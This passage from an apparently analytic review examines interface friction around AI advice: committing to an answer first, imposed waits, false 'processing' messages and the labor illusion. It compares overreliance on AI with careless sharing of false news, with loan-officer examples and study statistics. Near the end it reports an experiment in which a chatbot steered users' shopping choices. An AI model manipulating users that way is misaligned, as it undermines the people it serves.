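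Who answered first also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor answered first and in 3% where the AI did. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but it sometimes followed them anyway. A doctor may then mistake a repetition of their own diagnoses for independent confirmation. Software can prevent this by storing the doctor's first answer where the model cannot read it.

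### Right and wrong advice

Total accuracy can hide opposite effects on overreliance and underreliance. Of the experiments in the comparison above, only Fogliato and colleagues' reports the two separately. For findings on which radiologists normally agree, the results were:

| AI's assessment | Accuracy with AI shown at the start | Accuracy when the radiologist answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 94% |
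| Wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. If those figures were exact, the design would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in this study was wrong on about 6% of all findings, so radiologists who followed it more often were slightly more accurate overall. With 19 participants, the figures are very imprecise, and the four-point gain could be due to chance.

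In the meal experiment, asking people to commit to an answer first was among the steps that reduced overreliance. Committing first can also lead people to reject good advice, but this effect has had less attention. It is likely to be largest where people lack knowledge. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does. A doctor who has never heard of a disease cannot name it in her first answer, however carefully she thinks, and is better off if she listens to an AI that can. Sánchez describes forming one's own hypotheses before consulting the AI as part of well-judged reliance, but calls this a proposal that none of the reviewed studies tested directly.

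For the bank, this makes a first answer most useful on applications where the AI is weak, such as those from self-employed people if its record with them is poor. The bank could also ask for first answers on a random tenth of applications. Even if these didn't improve the decisions, they could show how its officers judge without the AI and whether they tend to change their minds in the right direction after seeing its answer.

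### Rating a headline is a different kind of commitment

Asking social media users to rate a headline's accuracy makes them consider whether its claim is true before they decide whether to share it. This differs from a commit-first design because users have already seen the headline when they rate it, so the rating cannot protect them from anchoring on its claim.

The officer's first answer, by contrast, is an independent answer to the question the AI is about to answer. It gives him something to compare with the recommendation, but also a position to defend. A user who has rated a headline as false has no adviser to resist, and sticking to her rating makes her share less of what she believes is false, as intended. The officer benefits from sticking to his answer only when he was right and the AI was wrong.

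A design closer to the headline rating would show the officer the AI's recommendation and ask him whether it is correct before he can accept it. The sharing experiments offer some support for that design, but very little for hiding the recommendation until he has given his own answer. The judge-advisor experiments are a better guide to hiding it.

### Committing before an essay or a program

When the AI produces an essay, the writer has no single answer to write down first and no scale for calculating the weight of advice. She can still commit to parts of the work. She might state her position, list the points the essay has to cover, or write a rough draft, as in one of Chen and Gero's chatbot designs. These commitments guard against different problems. For example, stating her position makes it obvious if the AI argues for another one, but doesn't test the AI's evidence.

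Listing the expected points before seeing the AI's answer can help a reader notice omissions, which are hard to spot in fluent text. Chen and Gero describe a study by Choi and colleagues in which experts labeled material with suggestions from a language model. The experts worked more than twice as fast, but their decisions shifted toward the model's, and they overlooked several rare but important concepts. An expert who had first listed the concepts she expected to find could have checked the suggestions against her list.

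Starting alone also takes time that people may not have. Zhi and colleagues, whose work Chen and Gero also summarize, found that early access to a language model could anchor which information and positions people later considered. Starting without the model could improve critical thinking, but only when people had enough time for the task. If the writer then hands her draft to the chatbot, as the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study did with their diagnoses, the reply may build on her view instead of being independent of it. That is fine if she wants help with her own argument, but not if she wants to find out whether it is wrong.

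When an AI writes code, the most useful thing to commit to beforehand may be what the program should do. Suppose a programmer at the bank asks an AI for a function that calculates late fees. Before seeing the code, she writes down that a payment five days late should incur a $10 fee and that a payment on the due date should incur none. She then runs the AI's code on both cases. She doesn't have to write her own version of the function, and a polished explanation of the code can't change the results she wrote down. Her tests will miss any situation she didn't think of, such as a due date that falls on a holiday. And if a test fails because she misremembered the fee, she may be tempted, like the officer, to trust what she wrote first, and may change code that was right.

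## Waiting before the AI's suggestion appears

Committing to an answer takes work, so a bank might hope to get some of the same benefit by making its loan officers wait for the AI's recommendation. An officer who has to wait 30 seconds may use them to form his own view of the application. He may also look at his phone, or decide that the AI must be working hard on a difficult case. Much depends on what he can do in the meantime:

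- **Time with the case:** He can read the application, but the recommendation has not appeared yet.
- **Time with the answer:** He can see the application and the recommendation, but he can't move on until a set time has passed.
- **Idle time:** He sees only a blank screen or a spinning wheel.

A delay protects the reviewer most against anchoring when he can study the application before the AI's recommendation appears. If the recommendation is already visible during the delay, he can check it, but it may already have influenced him. If he can see neither, the delay helps only if he remembers the application well enough to keep thinking about it.

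### Time with the case

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, gave people simple visual recognition tasks, some online and some in person, with advice from an algorithm. When the advice came slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less.

A change in general trust can't easily explain this pattern. If the wait had only impressed participants, they would have followed both kinds of algorithm more, and if it had only annoyed them, they would probably have followed both less. In interviews, the in-person participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare the algorithm's way of estimating with their own. The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment also gave people time to consider the case. It was one of the designs that together reduced overreliance.

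But the loan officer has to catch a good algorithm's occasional mistakes, which is different from telling a good algorithm from a bad one. Park and colleagues had serious decisions in mind, such as whether to consider someone for parole, but they used a visual task, which suits a short wait unusually well. A few more seconds of looking at a picture may improve an estimate, while the same time with a parole file may only be enough to read one more paragraph.

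### Time with the answer

Extra time can still help after the AI's answer appears. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class from facts such as absences and past failures. Participants practiced on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early.

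For eight of these students, the researchers replaced a correct AI prediction with the wrong one. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI about the other students only about 10% of the time, however long they had, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general.

This is at least as much evidence against rushing people as for making them wait. The researchers chose the four times after a trial run, to range from what people needed to what was sufficient. Officers who already take as long as they like might gain nothing from another 15 seconds. Each extra second raised disagreement with the planted errors by about one percentage point, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8.

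More time did little to help participants catch the AI's own mistakes. The AI was wrong about seven of the 28 other students. Participants disagreed with about 10% of the 28 predictions, or roughly three, so they caught fewer than half of the seven mistakes even if every disagreement was justified. Participants had the knowledge to spot the planted errors, much like the rice missing from the AI's list in the meal experiment.

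Rastogi and colleagues also worked out where extra time would be most useful. They split overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

*p* is how often the AI is right, *r* is the share of its right answers that people follow, and *w* is the share of its wrong answers they follow. Increasing the time from 10 to 25 seconds lowered *w* for the planted errors from 52% to 33%. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a drop of that size adds only 1.9 percentage points to accuracy, and a decrease in *r* of just over two points would cancel that gain. It therefore makes sense to give people more time when the AI is likely to be wrong.

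Their second experiment tested this with 479 people. The AI lacked three facts that participants could see, so participants sometimes had reason to disagree with it. Two groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One of these groups also saw whether the confidence was low or high.

| Group | Time per student | Accuracy for all students | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
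|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for everyone | About 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time chosen at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, confidence shown | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.9% | 43.8% |

More time alone made almost no difference. Participants caught significantly more of the errors the AI made with low confidence only when they also saw its confidence. No group saw the confidence without the change in timing, so the confidence label may account for the whole improvement.

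The largest difference was between people who had 25 seconds alone, who were right 62% of the time, and people who had the same 25 seconds with a wrong prediction in front of them, who were right 38% of the time. The extra time did not undo the influence of an answer they had already seen, which is a reason to put a delay before the recommendation instead of after it. Rastogi and colleagues did not test a delay before the recommendation.

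*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers weaker evidence for giving people time after the AI's answer appears rather than before. Participants stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the belief. Those who took longer after the recommendation were more likely to revise, while time spent on the original belief did not predict revision. However, participants answered by moving a slider, so those who revised may have taken longer because they had to move it.

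### Idle time

In *Counting the Wait*, Tan and Nov (2026) studied idle time in a task without AI advice. Their 425 participants answered counting questions about objects in computer-generated scenes, with a wait of 10, 30 or 60 seconds halfway through. Performance after the wait did not differ significantly between the groups. Everyone had to wait, so the experiment can't show whether the interruption itself hurt performance. But if empty time made people more careful, the 60-second group would probably have done best.

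A wait can turn into idle time even if the task stays on the screen. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The chatbot's first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and participants could see the task description throughout.

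Afterward, 140 participants reported noticing a delay and described how it affected them. Only five mentioned using the time, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question, and all five had waited nine seconds. Forty-three took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others may have used the time without mentioning it, but these results still differ greatly from those of Park and colleagues' interviews.

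One possible reason is that participants in Park and colleagues' study had to make their own estimates. Someone who has just asked a chatbot for a slogan has handed over the work and has little reason to start on it while waiting. A loan officer who must sign each decision may use the wait to think about the application, while one who has asked a chatbot to summarize the file may just wait for the summary.

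### What people infer from a slow answer

The wait also changed how participants rated the chatbot's answers, although the same model had written all of them. On a seven-point scale, they rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a two-second delay, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after two seconds and 6.44 after nine. Trust did not differ significantly, and Tan and colleagues did not measure overreliance, so the ratings alone do not show that people would accept more wrong answers after a wait.

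*Watching AI Think* (2026) gives some reason to worry that waiting might make people more willing to accept an AI's suggestion. Its participants used chatbots with a visible "thinking" display and commonly took the thinking time as a sign of effort. They reported trusting the chatbot more, and being more willing to accept its suggestions, when the display suggested expertise rather than emotional support.

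Earlier experiments seem to point the other way. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies with 1,928 people, using predictions about topics such as students' success, product sales and soccer matches. Participants read that a prediction had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause". They considered slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when they came from a person, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm. In one study, slowness raised the average rating of human predictions from 3.34 to 4.85 out of 7 and lowered that of algorithmic predictions from 4.91 to 4.69.

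The effect on algorithms was small in that study, but it can grow with experience. When people rated 12 soccer predictions from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow, the gap between the fast and slow algorithms' ratings widened from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the last. Slowness also affected choices in another study, where participants saw response times of about 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds and picked three predictions that would earn them a bonus if they came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices.

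These participants only read about the response times, so the results show what slowness suggests to people about an algorithm, separate from any effect of extra time to think. Park and colleagues' participants experienced the slow responses and had the extra time, which may be why they became better at judging the algorithm instead of simply trusting it less.

The conflict with Tan and colleagues remains, since their participants thought more highly of slow answers. The difference may depend on how hard people think the task is for the AI. Of the participants Efendić and colleagues asked about algorithms, 79% thought predicting sales was easy for one, so a slow prediction may have looked like a sign of trouble. In two smaller studies, the researchers described some predictions as very difficult because little information was available. For those, participants rated slow predictions as more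 accurate than fast ones. Efendić and colleagues concluded that this held for algorithms as well as people, but each study had only 100 participants.

Writing a slogan or advising a friend may seem harder for a machine than forecasting sales. The ratings also measured different things, since an answer can seem more thoughtful without seeming more accurate. Chatbot companies now offer both "fast" and "thinking" modes, so users may have learned since 2020 to associate a slow answer with a better one.

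The same 30 seconds could therefore make the loan officer trust the bank's tool less or more, regardless of whether a particular recommendation is right. If he thinks of the tool as a calculator, he may suspect that it is faulty and reject good recommendations. If he thinks it is reading the whole file, he may find its recommendations more convincing.

### The labor illusion

People also give credit for work they can watch. Buell and Norton called this the labor illusion in 2011, and *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarizes their experiments. On simulated travel and dating websites, users valued the service more if they watched a display of the search in progress than if they received identical results at once. The number of sites actually searched made no difference. The display helped at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, but ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

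Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. From March 2026, the website sometimes replayed a stored answer instead of generating a new one. New answers appeared gradually, typically over about four seconds, while stored ones usually appeared in a fraction of a second. Among votes that picked a winner, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also seven percentage points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared at once.

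Visitors may have credited the AI for effort they could see, or found the text easier to follow as it appeared gradually. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, how correct the same words seemed depended on how they were delivered.

In 324,029 conversations, Chen and colleagues found no detectable increase in votes for answers that took longer than usual to finish for their length. Tan and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because they delayed the first word, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the whole time until the last word.

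Longer waits made visitors to compar:IA less likely to ask a follow-up question. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations. Follow-up questions are one way to check an answer, so a long wait before every reply could lead to less checking. Tan and colleagues found no such drop in the number of questions, but their participants had tasks to finish, while visitors to compar:IA could leave at any time.

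### Why a pause before sharing is different

The loan officer may take a delay before the AI's recommendation as evidence about the quality of the advice, since the same software produces both and he can't see what it is doing while he waits. A pause before reposting gives a social media user no reason to think the post is better researched, because she has already seen it and the pause obviously comes from the platform, not the author. Similarly, a breathing exercise before Instagram opens doesn't make Instagram seem more careful.

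Waiting may give a user time to catch a wrong recommendation, but it may also make the AI seem to have worked carefully, so that the user accepts the recommendation more readily. Experiments on sharing cannot show which effect is larger, because a pause before sharing only gives people time to think. The 2026 studies of chatbot delays can't show this either, because they didn't measure how often people acted on wrong answers. Tan and colleagues recorded ratings and use of the chatbot, and Chen and colleagues recorded votes and follow-up questions. Park and colleagues found that participants who waited followed bad algorithms less, despite any impression of effort. This is encouraging, but the result comes from simple visual tasks.

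### A false "processing" message

During the wait in the meal experiment, participants saw a made-up message that the AI was processing the image. A bank could show a similar message while holding back a recommendation that its software had already calculated. This message would be untrue, and it may also strengthen the labor illusion.

Some artificial delays don't mislead people about anything important. According to *Slower by Design*, a blog post that quotes press coverage, Wells Fargo admitted slowing the eye scanner in its app because customers otherwise didn't realize it had worked. The scan was real, and the delay helped customers notice it. The programmers of compar:IA also added small pauses to make stored answers look new, though in practice the software cut the pauses short. Longer pauses would have hidden that an answer was stored, but would also have made the votes a fairer comparison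 of the texts.

A false processing message before a loan recommendation is harder to defend. It misleads the officer about how much work went into the advice, and because it appears before right and wrong recommendations alike, it can't help him tell them apart. If the AI takes longer on difficult applications, its actual response time might show him which ones deserve more attention, and a fixed wait would hide that.

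Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences* is more permissive, suggesting that managers could adjust response times so that staff trust algorithmic predictions more, because these predictions tend to be more accurate. This might help staff who reject too much good advice, but it would also make them more likely to accept the algorithm's mistakes. Staff who already follow the algorithm too often would make worse decisions.

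Tan and colleagues warn that people with little knowledge of a subject may be especially likely to overtrust slow answers, and that users can't easily check how long the processing really took. They cite a classification of deceptive designs that calls staged hesitation "performative deliberation". They also discuss benevolent deception, in which a designer misleads users for their own good, in this case to make them reflect. Whether such deception is acceptable depends partly on whether an honest alternative would work.

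An obvious message for an imposed wait is "The recommendation will appear in 30 seconds. Please read the application first." This gives the officer the same time with the case without implying that the AI is still working. But he might resent a wait he knows is deliberate, and a countdown could make this worse. Tan and Nov found that people were more frustrated when they saw the time remaining than when they saw the time elapsed, although waits with no clock felt longer than waits with a countdown.

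The bank could also ask the officer a question during the wait. Tan and colleagues suggest questions such as "What would you expect the answer to include?" If the officer had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the wait would become a light commit-first design.

The bank could test whether the false message does harm by running a trial on old applications whose outcomes it knows. One group of officers would see the accurate message, another would see "Processing application", and both would wait 30 seconds with the file open. If the second group accepted more wrong recommendations, the difference would come from what they believed about the AI, since both groups had the same time to think. A third group that received each recommendation immediately would show whether the wait was worthwhile.

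## Whether careless sharing and overreliance have the same cause

Accuracy prompts, commit-first designs and imposed waits can all get a person to look again, but a second look prevents a mistake only if the person can recognize it. The argument from social media to AI tools depends on the assumption that people can. Premise 2 is that friction works on social media by interrupting automatic action, and premise 3 is that overreliance on AI is automatic action of the same kind.

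### Four loan officers

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan because it has mistaken the applicant's monthly pay for her yearly pay. Four loan officers receive this recommendation along with her payslip. Anna and Ben know how to read the payslip, but Carl and Dana wouldn't notice the error even if they looked at it. Anna and Carl check every file, while Ben and Dana sign whatever the AI recommends.

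| Officer | Can recognize the error | Stops to check | Without friction | With friction that makes everyone check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Catches the error | Catches the error |
| Ben | Yes | No | Refuses the loan | Catches the error |
| Carl | No | Yes | Refuses the loan | Refuses the loan |
| Dana | No | No | Refuses the loan | Refuses the loan |

Friction alone helps only Ben. Carl and Dana need training or a clearer display of the applicant's pay, and friction only slows Anna down. The same table would describe four people about to repost a false headline, so the social media findings apply to AI advice only to the extent that people in both settings resemble Ben.

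The table leaves out people who knowingly repost false headlines. Researchers who study false news disagree about how common these people are and why others who share false headlines don't stop before reposting them.

### Inattention to accuracy

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) argue that many people who share false news are like Ben. In their account, people care more about accuracy than about anything else in a post, but social media draws their attention to pleasing followers or showing which group they belong to.

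The researchers showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it. People rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but were willing to share them only 5.9 points more often. A headline's fit with their politics made a bigger difference to sharing, at 19.3 points. For instance, 16% of Republicans believed a headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests, but 51% would consider sharing it. When asked how important it was to share only accurate content, participants most often answered "extremely important".

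Other research supports the claim that people can usually tell true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled accuracy ratings from 194,438 people in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, a large difference. They also erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones.

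To estimate how much false sharing each cause explains, Pennycook and colleagues had some participants judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. They compared these participants with a control group and attributed 51% of false sharing to inattention, because that portion disappeared when people had to consider accuracy. They attributed 33% to confusion, where people believed the headline, and 16% to preference, where people shared it without believing it.

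If these figures are right, asking people whether a headline is accurate before they decide whether to share it could prevent about half of false sharing (95% confidence interval 38% to 62%). The estimate may be too high for real feeds, because someone who has just told researchers that a headline is false may be embarrassed to share it a moment later, even if she cares little about accuracy when nobody asks.

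### Habit and partisan motive

In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (2023), Ceylan, Anderson and Wood argue that frequent sharers no longer weigh the consequences. Likes and comments reward them for sharing until seeing a post is enough to make them share it. In four studies with 2,476 participants, they measured habit partly by how much people agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking". The 15% of people with the strongest habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false headlines shared. They also shared more headlines that went against their own politics, which partisan motives do not explain.

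Like Ben, a habitual sharer does not pause, but may be harder to help. Ceylan and colleagues concluded from their second study that considering accuracy did not deter people with strong habits. *Report #12* from Transparent Replications, a project that checks published psychology studies, found that the data do not support this conclusion. Participants who first rated the headlines' accuracy became more discerning on average, and the study found no evidence that this gain depended on habit, so the result is consistent with everyone improving equally.

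The study also had no checks for careless participants. Someone who clicked at random would score near the middle of the habit scale, a high score for this group, and would share true and false headlines about equally often. Random clicking could therefore look like habitual sharing. The original researchers replied that they had since found the same pattern many times, including in studies with attention checks. Habit may well explain why some people share so much, but it is not established that they ignore questions about accuracy.

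The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, gives more weight to partisanship. It cites an analysis in which partisan motivation explained misinformation sharing better than any other model. Friction would do little to stop extreme partisans, who the statement notes may spread claims they know to be false to help their side.

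The evidence that people often share falsehoods knowingly is mixed. One proposed reward for doing so is approval from fellow partisans, but *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth* found evidence against it. In *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, people who shared political stories to attack or manipulate others were more likely to report having knowingly shared false ones, but this motive made no detectable difference to actual sharing. Partisans may also disagree about what is true without any motive to deceive. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* points out that they may have learned different things from different news outlets.

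Some people share a claim because they are unsure about it. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter about why they had shared information that might not be true. About 38% wanted a second opinion, and 37% found the information interesting. Someone can repost a claim to ask whether it is true, whereas a loan officer who accepts an AI recommendation has acted on it.

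### A quick answer and a considered one

If careless sharers are like Ben, giving them a chance to think should improve their judgment. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this with 1,012 people and 16 political headlines. One group judged the accuracy of each headline twice:

1. For the quick answer, they had seven seconds and had to keep a pattern of five dots in memory.
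2. For the considered answer, they saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked, with no pattern to remember.

A comparison group judged each headline once, without a time limit or a pattern.

When people reconsidered, they believed fewer false headlines, but their belief in true ones did not fall. Bago and colleagues found that more thinking did not make people more partisan, contrary to a rival theory that people would use it to defend their side. Deliberation corrected mistakes whether or not a headline suited a person's politics, and a preliminary test with 623 people and nonpolitical headlines gave a similar result.

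This is good evidence that thinking can correct a false belief. It is weaker evidence for friction, because people who answered twice did no better in the end than people who answered once at their own pace. Their second answer mainly corrected errors they had made because they were rushed and distracted the first time. Friction might do the same on a social media feed if people there are similarly rushed, and Bago and colleagues suggest that fast scrolling helps false news succeed. It may not help a loan officer who already spends ten minutes on each file.

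People's quick answers also seem to have influenced their considered ones. For headlines that went against their politics, people who had first answered in a hurry were worse at telling true from false than the comparison group, even after thinking again. If a bank requires officers to answer before they see the AI's recommendation, it should give them enough time to answer well.

### Following shortcuts or weighing effort

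Researchers who study AI advice also disagree about why people fail to stop. Buçinca and colleagues think people use their general impression of the AI as a shortcut. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, perhaps without realizing it.

In a simple version of this account, a person checks when

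*q* × *B* > *E*

Here *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong and that checking will reveal it, *B* is the value of correcting the mistake, and *E* is the effort that checking takes. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always reveals the error. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking gains a fifth of a cent on average, which is hardly worth any effort. At 50 cents per correct answer, the average gain is 10 cents.

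Vasconcelos and colleagues used those two payments in one of their five experiments, which involved 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so they could check the suggestion by following it instead of solving the maze.

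The experiments varied how hard the maze was, how easy the explanation was to check and how much a correct answer paid:

- Without explanations, people followed wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Drawing the path made no clear difference in either size, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where solving the task alone took the most work.
- Writing the path out as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce overreliance. People followed more wrong suggestions with this list than with the drawn path.
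- When the path turned blue after going through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.
- People followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

In the last experiment, 76 people chose whether to accept less money for solving mazes in exchange for an explanation. They gave up more money for a drawn path when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn path than for written directions. People seem to value an explanation more when it saves them more work.

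The effect of payment is the strongest evidence that overreliance is partly a choice. The other results also fit the shortcut account, because a blue line through a maze is obvious without much thought. Both accounts can describe the same person at different times. An officer may check the AI's first hundred recommendations, find almost no errors and then stop checking. His overreliance would resemble habitual sharing, with correct recommendations as the reward instead of likes.

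The mazes are a favorable case for explanations because the path showed the AI's whole route, and every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. An explanation for refusing a loan may list the applicant's debts correctly and still give them too much weight, and nothing like the maze's path would show where the reasoning went wrong.

### What each account predicts

The accounts imply different results from adding friction and from making errors easier to see.

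| Account | Adding friction | Making errors easier to see |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention to accuracy | Helps if it directs attention to accuracy | Helps mainly people who would otherwise believe the claim |
| Sharing habit | Helps while it breaks the routine, but may fade as people get used to it | Helps little if people share without looking |
| Partisan motive | Helps little | Helps little when people already know the claim is false |
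| Shortcuts in AI advice | Helps if it makes people think about the decision | Helps little until people look, unless the error is obvious |
| Weighing effort in AI advice | Helps if it makes relying on the AI more costly or checking cheaper | Helps most when the task is hard to do alone |

Vasconcelos and colleagues think cognitive forcing functions may work by making it take more time or effort to rely on the AI. A commit-first design fits this explanation. Once an officer has studied a file and written down his own answer, accepting the AI's answer no longer saves him that work. A 30-second wait with the file open has a similar effect, because he spends the 30 seconds whether or not he reads the file. An "Are you sure?" box adds only slightly to the effort of relying on the AI and doesn't make checking easier.

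The effort account also explains why De Jong and colleagues' full explanations reduced overreliance more than their partial ones, which left more of the thinking to the user.

Making errors easier to see may help less with sharing than with AI advice. Most people can already judge a headline in a few seconds when asked, so effort is often not what stops them from checking. An officer, however, may know how to check an AI recommendation and still not do it because it would take 20 minutes.

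### Finding errors on purpose

Friction can do little for people who cannot find an AI's errors even when they try. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could find errors in the judgments of an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 55% of errors of four points, but only 29% of errors of two points.

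Suppose loan officers did equally well with an AI that is wrong on 5 of every 100 applications. They would catch about 2 of the 5 errors and object to 9 or 10 of the 95 correct recommendations. Even if everyone checked every file, most errors would remain and about four in five objections would be mistaken. The real figures for loans could be better or worse, but it is unwise to assume that checking is enough.

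People are much better at catching errors in some other tasks. According to *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft medical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who remembers the appointment can compare the note with what the patient said. Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page shows what is missing. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

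Omissions are also hard to notice in AI reasoning. When *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of AI reasoning with planted flaws, they had the most trouble noticing missing steps. AI models tested as checkers had the same weakness, but they found 79% of omissions when given a list of error types, compared with 31% when asked generally to look for errors. Their rate of false alarms was the same either way. If people respond similarly, "Is any income missing from this summary?" would be a better question for a loan officer than "Have you checked this summary?" The experiment varied the instructions only for models, so this remains to be tested in people.

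A person's ability to find errors can also change. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a study of doctors who used AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After extensive use, their detection rate without AI fell from 28% to 22%. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. But if using AI does weaken the skill needed to check it, an officer who starts out like Ben may gradually become more like Dana, and a pause that would have helped him in his first year would no longer do so.

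People can also recognize a problem and still follow the AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants noticed an assistant steering their shopping choices but still often chose the product it promoted. Unlike partisans who share known falsehoods, these shoppers may have liked the product anyway, but in both cases recognizing the problem was not enough to change the decision.

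### How far the causes overlap

If careless sharing and overreliance had the same cause, people prone to one would probably be prone to the other. Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer a rough test of this. They measured 150 participants' susceptibility to misinformation, then studied how they responded to a manipulative chatbot. Less susceptible participants flagged slightly more of the chatbot's manipulative messages (correlation 0.19), but they were not significantly less likely to follow its recommendations. Participants who trusted AI more followed its recommendations more often (correlation 0.22).

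The result gives little reason to expect that someone who is careful with headlines will also be careful with AI advice. However, the sample was small, and susceptibility to misinformation differs from careless sharing.

The clearest overlap is among people who could recognize an error but do not check for one. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that this group accounts for about half of the sharing of false content. The meal experiment allows a similar estimate for AI advice. Seeing a wrong suggestion with a plain explanation lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, so roughly 41 of every 100 answers could have been right but were wrong because of the suggestion.

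The two estimates measure different things, so their similarity does not mean that the causes are equally common. Both come from tasks that ordinary people could do reasonably well, so friction will help fewer people where errors are harder to recognize, as they were for the experts who checked *EduPanel*'s ratings.

Even people who could recognize the error may have different reasons for not stopping. On Pennycook and colleagues' account, someone sharing a headline isn't thinking about accuracy, so a reminder can change what she pays attention to. A loan officer already knows that his decisions should be accurate, but he skips checking the AI's recommendation because he expects it to be right. That expectation is usually reasonable if the AI is right 95% of the time. Reminding him that accuracy matters wouldn't give him any new information. He needs a reason to doubt this particular recommendation,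 or an easier way to check it.

Premise 2 is therefore too simple. Interrupting people is not enough to improve what they share, because asking them how funny a headline was did not have the effect that asking about its accuracy did. Premise 3 is true of some overreliance, but it leaves out people who cannot find the error and people who have decided that checking isn't worth the effort.

A bank could find out which of these problems its own officers have before adding any friction. It could mix old applications that it knows the AI got wrong with others that the AI got right. One group of officers would review them as usual. The bank would tell a second group that some recommendations were wrong, and give them extra time and a bonus for finding those without rejecting good ones. Suppose the first group caught 20% of the errors and the second caught 50%. Better checking could then prevent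 up to 30 of every 100 errors, and friction might achieve part of that. To prevent the 50 that the second group missed, the bank would need better-trained officers, more information in the files or a more accurate AI.

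## What is lost when friction makes people decline

Friction that helps a loan officer catch the AI's mistakes can also lead the officer to reject good recommendations. Premise 4 of the argument from social media is that little is lost when friction makes people decline to act, or act later. This is usually true of sharing a post, but someone who declines an AI's recommendation still has to decide, and may choose something worse.

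### Not sharing and not accepting

Suppose a woman is about to repost a true story about her city's budget, but sees an accuracy prompt and decides not to. She has no task left to finish, and her followers can find the story elsewhere. More would be lost if she were the only witness to a flooded road and didn't post a warning, but few posts are that urgent.

The loan officer has to grant or refuse the loan whatever he thinks of the AI. With only two options, rejecting its recommendation gives him the right decision exactly when the recommendation is wrong. Declining is riskier with more options. In the 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, only one ingredient was the right one to remove, so anyone who rejected a correct suggestion was wrong. People who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to find the right ingredient, and even with the forcing designs they did so only about half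 the time.

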